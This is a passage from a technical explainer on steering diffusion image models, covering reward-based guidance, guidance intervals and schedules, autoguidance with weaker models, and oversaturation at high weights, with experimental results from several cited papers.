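| Constant 1.10 | 1.12 | 0.11 |
| Constant 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Constant 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Damped, rising from 0.44 to 4 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

A constant of 1.10 gives the right variance but overshoots the target, while 0.69 gives the right mean but more than twice the right variance. No constant can match both because the guidance needs to be weak while the outcome is uncertain and strong later.

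The proof requires a normal prior with equal variance in every direction, a quadratic rating, exact scores and infinitely small steps. It also requires a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds enough fresh noise to make the finished sample independent of the starting noise. The fresh noise grows without limit near pure noise, which makes the schedule unstable, so practical samplers add less. With less fresh noise, even the exact average shifts the mean too little and leaves too much variance, which partly offsets the one-guess error.

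For images, the remaining uncertainty varies by direction, and nobody knows it exactly. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore compute s² as if the prior were normal with standard deviation σ, and tune σ by experiment. In a simulation with a two-peaked rating, damping only partly corrected the excess concentration.

### Choosing between distant groups

Damping does not help when the best samples belong to a different group from the one the sampler is heading toward. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse a prior with half its mass centred at −μ and half at +μ, where negative values are rated −R and all others 0. The exact tilt puts a share 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) of the samples in the right-hand group, or 99.3 per cent at λR = 5. But the rating's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so random guesses almost never give the sampler any guidance. With any finite number of guesses, half the samples still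 end up in the left-hand group.

Choosing the best of n finished samples solves this problem because it compares ratings directly and needs no gradient. It fails only if all n samples land in the wrong group, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n). In a simulation, guidance with one guess put 50.2 per cent of the samples in the right-hand group. Picking the best of two, four and eight guided samples raised that to 74.0, 93.1 and 99.6 per cent, close to the values from the formula.

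Picking the best of n samples requires a larger n when good samples are rare. If the right-hand group holds only 1 per cent of the prior, even the best of 100 samples misses it 37 per cent of the time. n also acts as a kind of weight. In the example with equal groups, n = 7 roughly matches the exact tilt at λR = 5, while a larger n yields samples from the right-hand group more often than the tilt does.

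A rating that is flat within each group is the worst case for a gradient. When the simulation used a smooth, bell-shaped rating instead, one-guess guidance steered more samples into the better group. The theorem does not cover smooth ratings, so the evidence that they cause a similar failure comes from experiments.

The checkerboard experiment is the clearest of these. The prior was uniform over 18 squares of a checkerboard, the rating decreased smoothly with distance from one point, and λ was 10. The exact tilt is easy to sample here, so the researchers could compare every method with it. Spread is the sum of the variances in the two directions.

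| Method | Mean rating | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| One guess | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Eight guesses | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best of 2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best of 4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best of 4, damped with σ = 0.2 | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Guidance alone left too many samples in distant squares, so its mean rating was too low and its spread too large. The best of 2 came close to the exact tilt, but the best of 4 overshot it, with a higher mean rating and less than a quarter of the tilt's spread. Damping brought the best of 4 close to the tilt, but this match is less impressive than it looks because n and σ were both adjustable and the table compares only two numbers. With a real image model, the exact answer would not be available for tuning n and σ.

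### The FLUX.1 experiments

Dandapanthula and Boffi then guided FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, using four kinds of rating. Two were simple pixel formulas, which were unlikely to contain hidden flaws.

The blueness rating is the average of the blue channel minus the averages of the red and green channels. On a prompt for an artist by candlelight, one-guess guidance produced blue images that lost the artist or the candles, while damped guidance kept the artist and the warm light. On a prompt for a fox, one-guess guidance washed the orange out of the fur. With damping, the fox stayed orange while its sweater and the background turned blue. The masked-brightness rating compares a circle in the top-right corner with the rest of the picture. Undamped guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder the prompt asked for, while damped guidance kept him.

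Results were less clear with ImageReward, a scorer trained on human preferences. Undamped guidance did not produce the requested split scene of a miner above and below ground, and on a market prompt it brightened the lamps but left everything else dull. An archaeologist appeared without the requested brush, but some unguided images had that fault too, so guidance may not have caused it. Damping improved the results for all three prompts.

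These comparisons are only illustrations, because each condition had four images and the researchers describe the pictures without measuring quality or variety. The weights also make it hard to isolate the effect of damping. For the fox, the undamped weight was 100, while the damped weight at pure noise works out to 33. For the market, the undamped weight was 50 and the damped weight started at 67. The damped market run had the higher weight throughout, so a lower weight cannot explain its better picture. The researchers also rescaled every gradient to the same length, which changes the meaning of λ.

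In the vision-language experiment, a model that reads images and text judged whether a diner's neon sign clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". The rating was the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". The table gives the average probability of "Yes" after choosing the best of n images. Each average is estimated from 20 images per method.

| Method | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
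| One guess | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Eight guesses | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| One guess, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Without selection, one-guess guidance scored lower than no guidance on the rating it was meant to raise. Damping removed that loss, but its small advantage over unguided images is within the margin of error. At n = 16 the methods are practically equal. On this prompt, the starting noise mattered more than the guidance. An unguided image took 7 to 15 seconds to generate, compared with 11 to 23 seconds for guidance with one guess and 37 to 76 with eight, so choosing among unguided images was the fastest way to get a legible sign.

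### Limits on exact tilting

Better approximations of the average may still leave some tilted distributions out of reach. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, studied which ratings allow efficient sampling when the model's scores are exact. A linear rating, r(x) = v · x, turns out to be easy. At each noise level, with λ = 1, the score of the tilted distribution is

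v / √ᾱₜ + the prior's score at the shifted point x + ((1 − ᾱₜ) / √ᾱₜ) · v

The sampler needs only one evaluation of the network at the shifted point, and no guesses about the clean sample.

Sampling from a distribution tilted by a negative quadratic rating can be intractable even if the rating depends on a single direction. The proof uses a prior in which each coordinate of x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given a list of whole numbers w, the rating is a negative multiple of (w · x)², so it is highest when the signs divide the numbers into two groups with equal sums. An efficient sampler for the tilted distribution would find such a division whenever one exists. It could then be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently with a randomized algorithm, which most computer scientists consider unlikely to be possible.

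The rating −(x − a)² is of the same general type, but its average is easy to compute under a normal prior, so the difficulty depends on the prior as well as the rating. The hard cases also need exponentially large coefficients, so the theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with their size. Moitra and colleagues doubt that such an algorithm exists.

Their follow-up, *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026), gives an efficient method for convex ratings that depend on only a few directions. It also covers the case where a penalty on the squared distance each sample moves replaces the KL divergence. With this penalty, the sampler draws an ordinary sample and moves it to the point with the best balance of rating and distance. Finding that point is a tractable optimization problem for concave ratings, including negative quadratics.

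This also changes the target distribution. In an example from Moitra and colleagues, the prior has two equal groups centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the rating is −0.15(x − 2)². The tilted distribution has 11 per cent of its samples in the left group and the rest in the right. Under the distance penalty, a sample at y moves to 1 + y/2, so the left group ends up centred at 0. The prior's density there is about 3 per cent of its density at the centre of either group, so half of the samples cluster in a region where the original model seldom produces any.

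## Choosing the noise levels at which to guide

Samplers usually apply the same guidance weight at every step, although different steps determine different parts of the image. The noise level σ = √((1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ) is the size of the noise relative to the clean signal. At σ = 14.6, where Stable Diffusion XL starts, noise hides every individual value in the image. Averaging over a block of 32 by 32 values reduces the noise by a factor of 32, to about 0.46, so the network can already detect large light and dark areas. High noise levels therefore determine the layout and overall colour, middle levels determine the content, and low levels determine texture and fine edges.

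Guidance also acts differently at each noise level. Its push is proportional to the gap between the conditional and unconditional denoised estimates. This gap has an exact formula in the earlier example with clean values of −1 and +1, and the table gives its value at both ends of the range that holds about 95 per cent of the noisy "right" values.

| ᾱₜ | σ | Gap for the lowest values | Gap for the highest values |
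|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.76 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At high noise, guidance pushes every sample in nearly the same direction and by nearly the same amount. A large weight therefore moves most images toward the most common kinds before their layouts diverge, so the results resemble a few templates. At medium noise, guidance pushes hard on samples that look like the wrong class and barely changes the rest. At low noise, the noisy image already determines the clean one, so the two estimates agree and the weight has almost no effect.

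### Guidance in a limited interval

Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues proposed guiding only at middle noise levels in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024). Their sampler uses the weight γ when the noise level σ is between a lower limit σ_lo and an upper limit σ_hi, and plain conditional sampling (γ = 1) elsewhere.

The first test used one-dimensional data with exact denoisers, where two clusters matched the request. With a guidance weight of γ = 6 at every noise level, samples drifted far outside the noisy data early on, and almost all ended in one cluster. Switching guidance off at high noise restored both clusters, and switching it off at low noise as well changed little. With exact denoisers, conditional sampling is already perfect without guidance, so this example can show only the harm guidance does, not why it helps real models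 at middle noise levels. That question also bears on guiding with a weaker version of the same model.

On ImageNet at 512 pixels, they searched a full grid of guidance weights and noise-level limits for three models: EDM2-S and EDM2-XXL, a small and a large version of the leading model at the time, and DiT-XL/2, a transformer-based diffusion model.

| Model | FID, guided throughout | Best γ | FID, guided in the interval | Best γ | Interval for σ |
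|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.4 | 1.68 | 2.1 | 0.28 to 2.90 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.2 | 1.40 | 2.0 | 0.19 to 1.61 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 1.5 | 2.40 | 2.5 | 0.34 to 1.02 |

The small model with an interval beat the large one without it, despite having less than a fifth as many parameters. The comparison somewhat favours the interval method, which had two extra settings to tune on the reported metric. But the same interval also lowered FID for EDM2-S at other step counts, from 2.49 to 1.84 with 16 steps and from 2.27 to 1.70 with 64.

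In the ablations, the upper limit of the guidance interval mattered most. Raising it too far worsened FID because the samples lost variety, and lowering it too far removed useful guidance. The lower limit had only a weak effect. FID depended much less on the exact weight when guidance was limited to the interval. The improvement in FID came mainly from higher recall, with little change in precision.

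Tapering the weight toward the ends of the interval gave no improvement over switching it on and off. Tests that turned guidance on or off one step at a time consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that the harm accumulates over successive steps. Testing steps individually is therefore a poor way to choose them. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend setting the lower limit to zero, finding the best upper limit, and only then raising the lower one. A first pass can compute FID on 5,000 images instead of 50,000.

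The best interval depends on the metric. For EDM2-XXL, the best interval under a distance based on DINOv2 features ran from 0.60 to 5.00, with γ = 2.9. Its upper limit is three times as high as that of the interval tuned for FID.

The settings for Stable Diffusion XL were chosen by eye, with a guidance weight of γ = 16 applied only at noise levels σ between 0.28 and 5.42. Ordinary guidance at a low weight gave varied but fuzzy images, and a high weight made them crisp but oversaturated and alike. Limiting guidance to the interval kept the images crisp and preserved much of their variety. Raising γ within the interval sharpened details while leaving the layout and palette largely unchanged, though very large weights still oversaturated the colours. The comparison used no metric or user study, so the evidence for text-to-image models is weaker than for ImageNet.

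### A sampler with 32 steps

The published noise levels for Stable Diffusion XL start with 14.61, 13.41 and 12.28 and end at 0.03, followed by zero. Their cube roots are evenly spaced, so a user can calculate which steps fall inside the guidance interval.

| Steps | σ at the start of these steps | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 14.61 to 6.08 | No |
| 11 to 26 | 5.42 to 0.38 | Yes |
| 27 to 32 | 0.28 to 0.03 | No |

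The researchers used a Heun sampler, which runs the network twice per step to follow the path more accurately, except at the last step, where it runs once. Its 32 steps therefore take 63 conditional evaluations. Guiding every step adds 63 unconditional evaluations, for a total of 126. Guiding only 16 steps adds 32, for a total of 95, which is about 25 per cent fewer. This agrees with the speed-up of over 20 per cent that they report.

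The next table shows how moving one limit changes the amount of computation and which symptoms to check for afterwards. The symptoms come from the paper's visual comparison on this model.

| Change | Guided steps | Evaluations | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise σ_hi to 9.27 | 6 to 26 | 105 | Simplified layouts, similar images across seeds, oversaturated colour |
| Lower σ_hi to 2.82 | 16 to 26 | 85 | Cluttered layouts, bland colour |
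| Lower σ_lo to 0 | 11 to 32 | 106 | Whether anything improves for the extra cost |
| Raise σ_lo to 0.80 | 11 to 22 | 87 | Loss of crisp detail, probably slight |

After any such change, γ should be swept again with the same seeds, because the best weight depends on how many steps receive it. The limits should be stored as noise levels rather than step numbers, because the same step numbers cover different noise levels when the step count changes. On a 64-step version of this sampler, steps 11 to 26 would run from σ = 9.3 down to 3.8, mostly above the recommended upper limit.

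### Schedules that rise or peak

A schedule can change the guidance weight gradually instead of switching guidance on and off. *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers* (Wang, Dufour and colleagues, 2024) compared several schedule shapes, each with the same total guidance. On CIFAR-10, schedules whose weight rose during sampling beat a constant weight, and falling ones did clearly worse. At the default weight of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a linear rise improved FID by 17 per cent. In a user study, over 60 per cent of participants found the images from rising schedules more realistic and better matched to the prompt, and about 80 per cent found them more varied.

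Wang and colleagues found that too little early guidance produced people with three legs, four-legged animals with five, and misplaced objects, especially when the overall weight was low. They therefore tried a linearly increasing weight with a minimum value. On Stable Diffusion XL, the best minimum was γ = 5, which gave an FID of 18.2, compared with 24.9 for constant guidance. The best minimum was 3 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.5 for Stable Diffusion 3, so this setting does not carry over between models.

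Jin and colleagues, whose stage-wise analysis predicts harm from strong guidance both early and late, proposed a weight that rises until halfway and then falls. Jiang and Ma reached another peaked schedule from their formula for the distribution that guidance samples. In that formula, the contribution of each moment is proportional to the guidance weight minus 1 and to β, the rate at which noise enters. In their example β grows 200-fold between low and high noise, so a constant weight acts mainly at high noise. Their schedule is

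γ(t) = 1 + C · (γ̄ − 1) · (1 − ᾱₜ)√ᾱₜ / β(t)

where γ̄ is the nominal weight and C keeps the total guidance equal to that of a constant γ̄. Dividing by β evens out the contributions. The factor √ᾱₜ favours steps where more of the clean signal is present, and 1 − ᾱₜ reduces the weight near the end, where small errors in the predicted noise become large errors in the score.

The table compares the three schedules at an average γ of 7. The last row uses the noise schedule from Jiang and Ma's example.

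| Schedule | Start | 20% done | 50% done | 80% done | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rise | 1.0 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| Rise and fall | 1.0 | 5.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Jiang and Ma | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 15.8 | 1.0 |

All three start with weak guidance, as do the interval and the damping schedule for external scorers, but the recommended starting weights differ. On Stable Diffusion XL, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use γ = 1 above σ = 5.42, whereas Wang and colleagues got their best results with weights that never fell below 5. Wang and colleagues also report that lowering the weight at some steps worked better than removing guidance there entirely. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues judged their results by eye, Wang and colleagues used FID and CLIP score, and neither group tested the other's setting.

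Two studies disagree about late guidance partly because one describes sampling by step and the other by noise level. Wang and colleagues found that removing guidance late in sampling made FID much worse, while Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found guidance largely unnecessary at low noise. In the 1,000-step noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the last third of the steps begins at σ of about 1.5, close to the upper limit of 1.61 for guiding EDM2-XXL. Many of the steps that Wang and colleagues count as late are therefore at noise levels that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues count as middle.

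Jin and colleagues compared their schedule with an interval on Stable Diffusion 3.5, using 10 network evaluations and an average γ of 9. Higher values are better for ImageReward and variety.

| Schedule | FID | ImageReward | Saturation | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 38.99 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Interval | 28.41 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 1.16 |
| Rise and fall | 30.26 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 1.22 |

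Both alternatives clearly beat a constant weight here, but which of them is better depends on the metric. At an average γ of 3, though, constant guidance had the highest ImageReward of the three, 0.89, so much of their benefit comes from reducing the damage that guidance does at high weights.

Their evidence for the separate stages is less consistent. Strong early guidance did make images of a bathroom converge on large windows and cool tones. But when they varied where their guidance schedule peaked, variety was higher with the peak at 20 per cent of the steps (1.22) than at 80 per cent (1.16), the opposite of what we would expect if early guidance reduced variety. FID and saturation were worst with the early peak, so distorted images may have inflated the variety measure.

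To test late guidance, they added a small disturbance partway through sampling and measured how far the finished images differed. The difference was 0.0025 with strong late guidance and 0.0103 with a constant weight. However, the schedule with strong late guidance also used weaker guidance in the middle, which could have kept the disturbance from growing. The published figures come from a single prompt.

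Jiang and Ma's schedule also compares best with constant guidance at high weights. On Stable Diffusion XL with 8 steps and a nominal γ of 7, constant guidance had the better FID, 72.9 against 76.8. At γ = 15, the schedule had the better FID, 73.5 against 79.0, and the better ImageReward, 0.39 against −0.05. More steps narrowed its lead, which on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at γ = 23 fell from 7.8 FID points with 8 steps to 2.8 with 32.

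Guiding only within an interval did worst in most of these tests, but they are weak evidence about a tuned interval, because Jiang and Ma used the same range of timesteps for every model. They also raised the weight inside the interval to keep the total equal, so a nominal γ of 23 became 37.7. Their ablation also suggests a simpler schedule, dividing by β alone. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at γ = 23, this gave an FID of 73.2, slightly better than the full formula's 74.5, but a slightly lower ImageReward.

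The schedule can also be learned. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* adjusts one weight per step to bring the sampler's actual output closer to a tilted target distribution. The learned schedules matched or outperformed constant guidance on ImageNet and Stable Diffusion XL, and they too concentrated guidance at particular noise levels.

An interval is a sensible first choice for a new model because it also reduces computation, whereas a smooth schedule still needs both predictions at nearly every step. If the interval produces extra limbs or cluttered layouts, a low but nonzero weight at high noise is worth trying.

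### Models with the weight trained in

Some newer models take the guidance weight as an input and produce the guided prediction in one evaluation. The experiments above used models that compute the conditional and unconditional predictions separately, so they do not show that the same intervals work when the weight is an input. A user can still change the input from step to step, and early guidance may also reduce variety in these models if the network closely imitates ordinary guidance. However, limiting guidance to an interval saves no time because there is no unconditional evaluation to skip. Setting the input to 1 outside the interval may also fail if training never included a weight that low. A safer test is to lower the input at high noise to the smallest value used in training and compare layouts and colours on fixed seeds.

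## Guiding with a weaker version of the same model

Classifier-free guidance makes images match the request more closely, but it also makes them sharper, which strengthening the request does not obviously explain. Karras et al. (2024) argue in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* that the method both strengthens the condition and steers away from the mistakes of a worse model, the unconditional one. The unconditional model is worse because it must cover every class and usually gets only a small share of the training. Without guidance, EDM2-S reaches an FID of 2.56 on ImageNet at 512 pixels when it receives the class label and 11.67 when it does not.

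Their method, autoguidance, keeps only the second effect. A smaller or less trained version of the model, with the same condition, replaces the unconditional one:

guided prediction = γ · strong prediction + (1 − γ) · weak prediction

At γ = 1 the strong model runs unguided. The formula does not require a condition, so it also works for models that take no label.

### Why the difference points toward better samples

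Karras and colleagues tested the idea on points in a plane. Each of two classes formed a thin, branching tree, built from 1,016 small normal distributions so that the true density was known. A small diffusion model trained on these data generated many points in the empty space between branches, which correspond to broken images in an image model.

"Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself" traces these outliers to the training loss, which heavily penalises a model for missing any part of the data. A network of limited capacity therefore spreads its density too widely, and a weaker network spreads it further. Guidance follows the gradient of log(p_strong / p_weak). Away from a branch, the strong model's density falls faster than the weak model's, so the ratio falls and its gradient points back toward the branch.

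Classifier-free guidance at γ = 4 removed the outliers but emptied whole branches near the other class. Multiplying every score by 1.4 also concentrated the samples, but left the outer branches empty. Autoguidance at γ = 3 removed the outliers and kept the branches. The weak network had half as many features per layer as the strong one and was trained for an eighth as many steps.

Suppose that, in a cross-section through one branch, the true density at some noise level is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, while the strong model has learned a variance of 1.2 and the weak model a variance of 2. Guidance with weight γ then follows the score of a normal density whose variance v satisfies 1/v = γ/1.2 − (γ − 1)/2.

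| γ | Variance | Mean, weak model centred at 0 | Mean, weak model centred at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0 | 1.17 |

At γ = 1.5 the two errors cancel exactly. The last column shows the case where the weak model is unconditional and the other classes lie to the left. The variance shrinks as before, but the samples also move away from the other classes. This shift strengthens the condition and empties the branches. The formula that Pfrommer and colleagues derived for a mixture guided by one broad distribution also covers autoguidance.

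In classifier-free guidance, the difference between the conditional and unconditional distributions pushes samples off course. This does the most harm at high noise levels, which is why it helps to apply guidance only over a limited interval of noise levels. Both models in autoguidance model the same distribution, so this push is absent. Adding an interval to autoguidance reduced its benefit.

Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, measured the two effects in a small ImageNet model, using a much larger one as a stand-in for a perfect denoiser. Above a noise level of σ ≈ 5, the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions was fifteen times the small model's own squared error. Almost all of that difference was information about the label, and guidance at those levels worsened FID. Below σ ≈ 3, the difference was smaller than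 the model's error, and guidance improved FID by 4 to 10 per cent. The share of the difference that depended on the training seed, and so could not be label information, grew from 17 to 42 per cent. The rest could be label information or errors common to every training run, so the measurement supports the distinction between the two effects but does not determine their proportions.

### Results and settings on ImageNet

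The table gives FID for the EDM2 models. The fraction after each weak model's size is its training relative to the strong model's.

| Strong model | No guidance | Classifier-free | Autoguidance | γ for autoguidance | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 64 px | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.01 | 1.70 | XS, 1/8 |
| EDM2-S, 512 px | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.34 | 2.10 | XS, 1/16 |
| EDM2-XXL, 512 px | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.25 | 2.05 | M, 1/3.5 |
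| EDM2-S without labels, 512 px | 11.67 | not applicable | 3.86 | 2.85 | XS, 1/16 |

At 512 pixels, autoguidance also beat the limited interval's FIDs of 1.68 (S) and 1.40 (XXL). For the XXL model, the distance based on DINOv2 features fell from 29.16 with the interval to 24.18 with autoguidance, so the gain does not depend on the network used to compute FID. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Karras and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each metric, in about 30,000 evaluations in total, and reported the best of three final runs.

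Training the weak model less helps more than making it smaller. With EDM2-S at 512 pixels, reducing only the weak model's training gave an FID of 1.51, and reducing only its size gave 2.13. Halving the weak model's training again changed little, while doubling it made the results slightly worse. An even smaller network, XXS, made FID very sensitive to γ. EDM2 samples with network weights averaged over part of the training run, and the two models work best with different averaging lengths. Using one length for both raised FID from 1.34 to 1.53.

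Training the weak model adds about 3.6 per cent to the training compute for the S model and 11 per cent for XXL. An early checkpoint of the main model can also serve as the weak model. In *Representation Conditioning for Generation*, Razavi, Leng and Zheng (2026) guided a model trained for 2.4 million steps with its own checkpoint from step 125,000, which lowered FID from 2.21 to 1.80. The choice of checkpoint can matter. When *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) applied autoguidance to text models, only early checkpoints worked as guides.

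### The two models must have the same kind of fault

To test this requirement, Karras and colleagues damaged a good model in two known ways: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and extra noise in the input. The undamaged model had an FID of 2.56.

| Damage to the strong model | Damage to the weak model | FID, strong | FID, weak | Best FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
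| 5% dropout | 10% dropout | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 |
| 10% more noise | 20% more noise | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 |
| Dropout | More noise | 4.98 | 9.73 | 4.98 |
| More noise | Dropout | 3.96 | 15.00 | 3.96 |

Where the faults matched, guidance undid nearly all the damage. Where they did not, every weight above 1 made the samples worse.

Adding a second direction to the cross-section example shows why. Suppose the strong model is too wide only in the first direction (variances 1.2 and 1) and the weak model is too wide only in the second (variances 1 and 2). At γ = 1.5, the guided variances are 1.33 and 0.80. Guidance has increased the strong model's error in the first direction and introduced an error in the second, which the strong model had learned correctly.

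Real models do not have these artificial faults. Artificially weakening the undamaged EDM2 model did not produce a useful guide, and neither did reducing the precision of an already compressed model's weights even further.

### Does guidance really correct errors?

Backour and colleagues found that guidance usually increases the average distance between the prediction and the clean image. If guidance cancelled errors at each step, as it does at γ = 1.5 in the example, it should reduce that distance. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with classifier-free guidance, the published weight of γ = 4.5 raised the denoising error at every step, by up to four times. For most of the models and guidance methods they tested, including autoguidance, the error was lowest at a weight of 1 or less.

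They propose that guidance restores variance instead. Because denoised estimates are averages, they vary less than real images do. In their simplified account, a network predicts the mean of the m clean images that it effectively saw for a given noisy input. Its random error then has the same shape as the spread of possible clean images, but 1/m of the variance. For two independently trained models, the guided prediction has

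γ² / m_strong + (γ − 1)² / m_weak

times the variance of the possible clean images. With m = 16 for the strong model and 4 for the weak one, this equals 1 at γ = 2.5, where a guided prediction varies as much as a real clean image would.

The equation also has a negative solution, which guides the weaker model away from the stronger one. Backour and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained on different pictures. Guiding either model away from the other improved FID over both unguided models. If one model's errors were just larger versions of the other's, guidance should help in only one direction. For some other pairs, guidance did not help in both directions, and nobody yet knows what distinguishes these pairs from the ones where it does.

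The variance-matching rule also predicts the weights that people use for classifier-free guidance. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it gives 7.44, close to the published value of 7.5. The FID-tuned weights for EDM2 are lower than the rule predicts, for both classifier-free guidance and autoguidance. This mismatch may be partly due to FID. In a blind study of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 41 raters, people preferred the rule's γ = 4.14 to the FID-optimal 1.6. But that study used classifier-free guidance, so the rule remains untested as a way to set the weight for autoguidance.

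The two explanations largely agree on how to choose a weak model, since both require its errors to lie along the same directions as the main model's. Backour and colleagues found this alignment at all noise levels for autoguidance, but not at high noise for classifier-free guidance. They add that a late checkpoint shares some of its random errors with the final model, and these cancel in the difference, so it needs a larger γ than a separately trained model. In their test, this mattered only for checkpoints at least halfway through training.

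### When the weight is too high, and what is missing

High weights can still degrade samples under autoguidance. In the cross-section example, the variance is below the true value when γ exceeds 1.5. The images that Karras and colleagues show at γ = 4 have oversaturated colours and other artefacts, although their compositions are much more varied than under classifier-free guidance at the same weight.

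Razavi and colleagues saw oversaturation above γ ≈ 2 and measured a likely cause. The component of the weak-to-strong difference parallel to the strong model's denoised estimate had 50 to 60 per cent of the difference's length. This component only rescales the estimate, and a large γ multiplies it. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) likewise attributes the decline at large weights, under both kinds of guidance, to the amplification of small differences between the models, such as colour saturation.

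The method also adds no deliberate pull toward the condition. Both models receive the same prompt, so if both ignore the word "red", their difference contains nothing that would make the hat red. It may help a little when the weak model follows the prompt less well, but that is incidental. Users who need a closer match to the prompt can add both differences to the strong prediction:

strong + (γ_u − 1)(strong − unconditional) + (γ_w − 1)(strong − weak)

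Here γ_u sets the strength of the condition and γ_w the strength of the quality correction. Karras and colleagues tried such mixtures on DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model from 2023, using its medium-sized version to guide the extra-large one. In images of a blue jay on a basket of macarons, classifier-free guidance simplified the style and layout, while autoguidance preserved more of both. They compared the images by eye and applied this guidance only to the first of the model's three stages, so the result is weak evidence about current text-to-image models.

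Most users of such models cannot repeat the experiment, because developers rarely release a smaller version or an early checkpoint. Even when they do, the training data may have changed between checkpoints, in which case the two models would have different targets.

### Making the weak model from the strong one

Several methods disturb the original model instead of using a second one. Many of them alter attention, which lets each patch of an image draw information from the others. Perturbed-attention guidance (PAG) makes each patch attend only to itself in selected layers, which damages the structure of the picture. Smoothed energy guidance (SEG) blurs the attention instead. An older method, self-attention guidance (SAG), blurs the parts of the input that receive the most attention. In *An overview of classifier-free diffusion guidance*, Adaloglou and Kaiser (2024) put SAG's FID gain at under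 10 per cent and point out that all three methods require the user to pick layers. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) trains a copy of the model on the model's own output, which takes more compute but avoids having to pick layers.

Choosing whole layers to disturb is crude. In *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection*, Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2025) disturbed single attention heads, the parallel units within a layer, in Stable Diffusion 3. One head consistently slanted the picture, while others darkened it or turned it blue. Disturbing fewer than ten well-chosen heads gave better results than disturbing the best whole layer. Disturbing too many produced oversaturated, oversimplified images, much as too high a weight does. To address this, SoftPAG moves each chosen head only part of the way toward a state where each position attends only to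 itself, so the user can adjust both γ and how much the model is weakened.

Other recent methods weaken the model at random or train it to run in a weaker form. *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2025) skips random blocks of the network, and *In-situ Autoguidance* (Gu and Hou, 2025) gets the worse prediction from a randomised pass through the same network. *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trains a model whose decoder can run with or without a compact learned description of the image, and guides away from the version without it.

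It is uncertain whether these disturbances resemble the strong model's real faults, given that artificial damage failed on EDM2. The best comparison on text-to-image models is discouraging. *Guidance Matters* tested eight methods, including PAG, SAG and SEG, on models that included SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. For each method, it measured how far the guided prediction moved along the line from the unconditional to the conditional prediction. The effective γ is the weight at which plain classifier-free guidance moves the prediction equally far along that line. A method with a nominal γ of 5.5 but an effective γ of 8 should therefore be compared with plain guidance at 8.

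Against that baseline, the win rates of all the methods fell sharply, and raising γ alone was competitive with most of them. Much of their apparent gain therefore came from stronger classifier-free guidance. The study used automatic preference scorers, which favour high guidance weights, but matching the weights removes much of that advantage. It did not test autoguidance with a separately trained weak model, so it is not evidence against the ImageNet results. It is worth running the same comparison before adopting a weak model derived from the main one, since this requires an extra network evaluation.

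## Correcting colour and contrast at high weights

Guiding only at middle noise levels or with a weaker model raises the weight at which samples become oversaturated, but very large weights still oversaturate them. Other methods keep the high weight and correct the guided estimate at each step. They add almost no computation because they only recombine predictions the sampler has already made.

### How colours leave their range

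Image models usually represent pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, and no clean training image falls outside that range. The paper that introduced Imagen, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), found that high guidance weights push the denoised estimate outside that range.

Suppose the conditional estimate for two neighbouring pixels is (0.6, 0.8) and the unconditional estimate is (0.5, 0.5), a difference of (0.1, 0.3). At γ = 5, guidance adds four times this difference to the conditional estimate, which gives (1.0, 2.0). No real pixel has the value 2.0, but the sampler still moves the noisy image toward it, so the network's next input may be brighter than any training image at that noise level. The network computes both new estimates from this input, and guidance extrapolates from them again. Saharia and colleagues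 report that the results look unnatural and that sampling sometimes diverges.

### Clipping and rescaling

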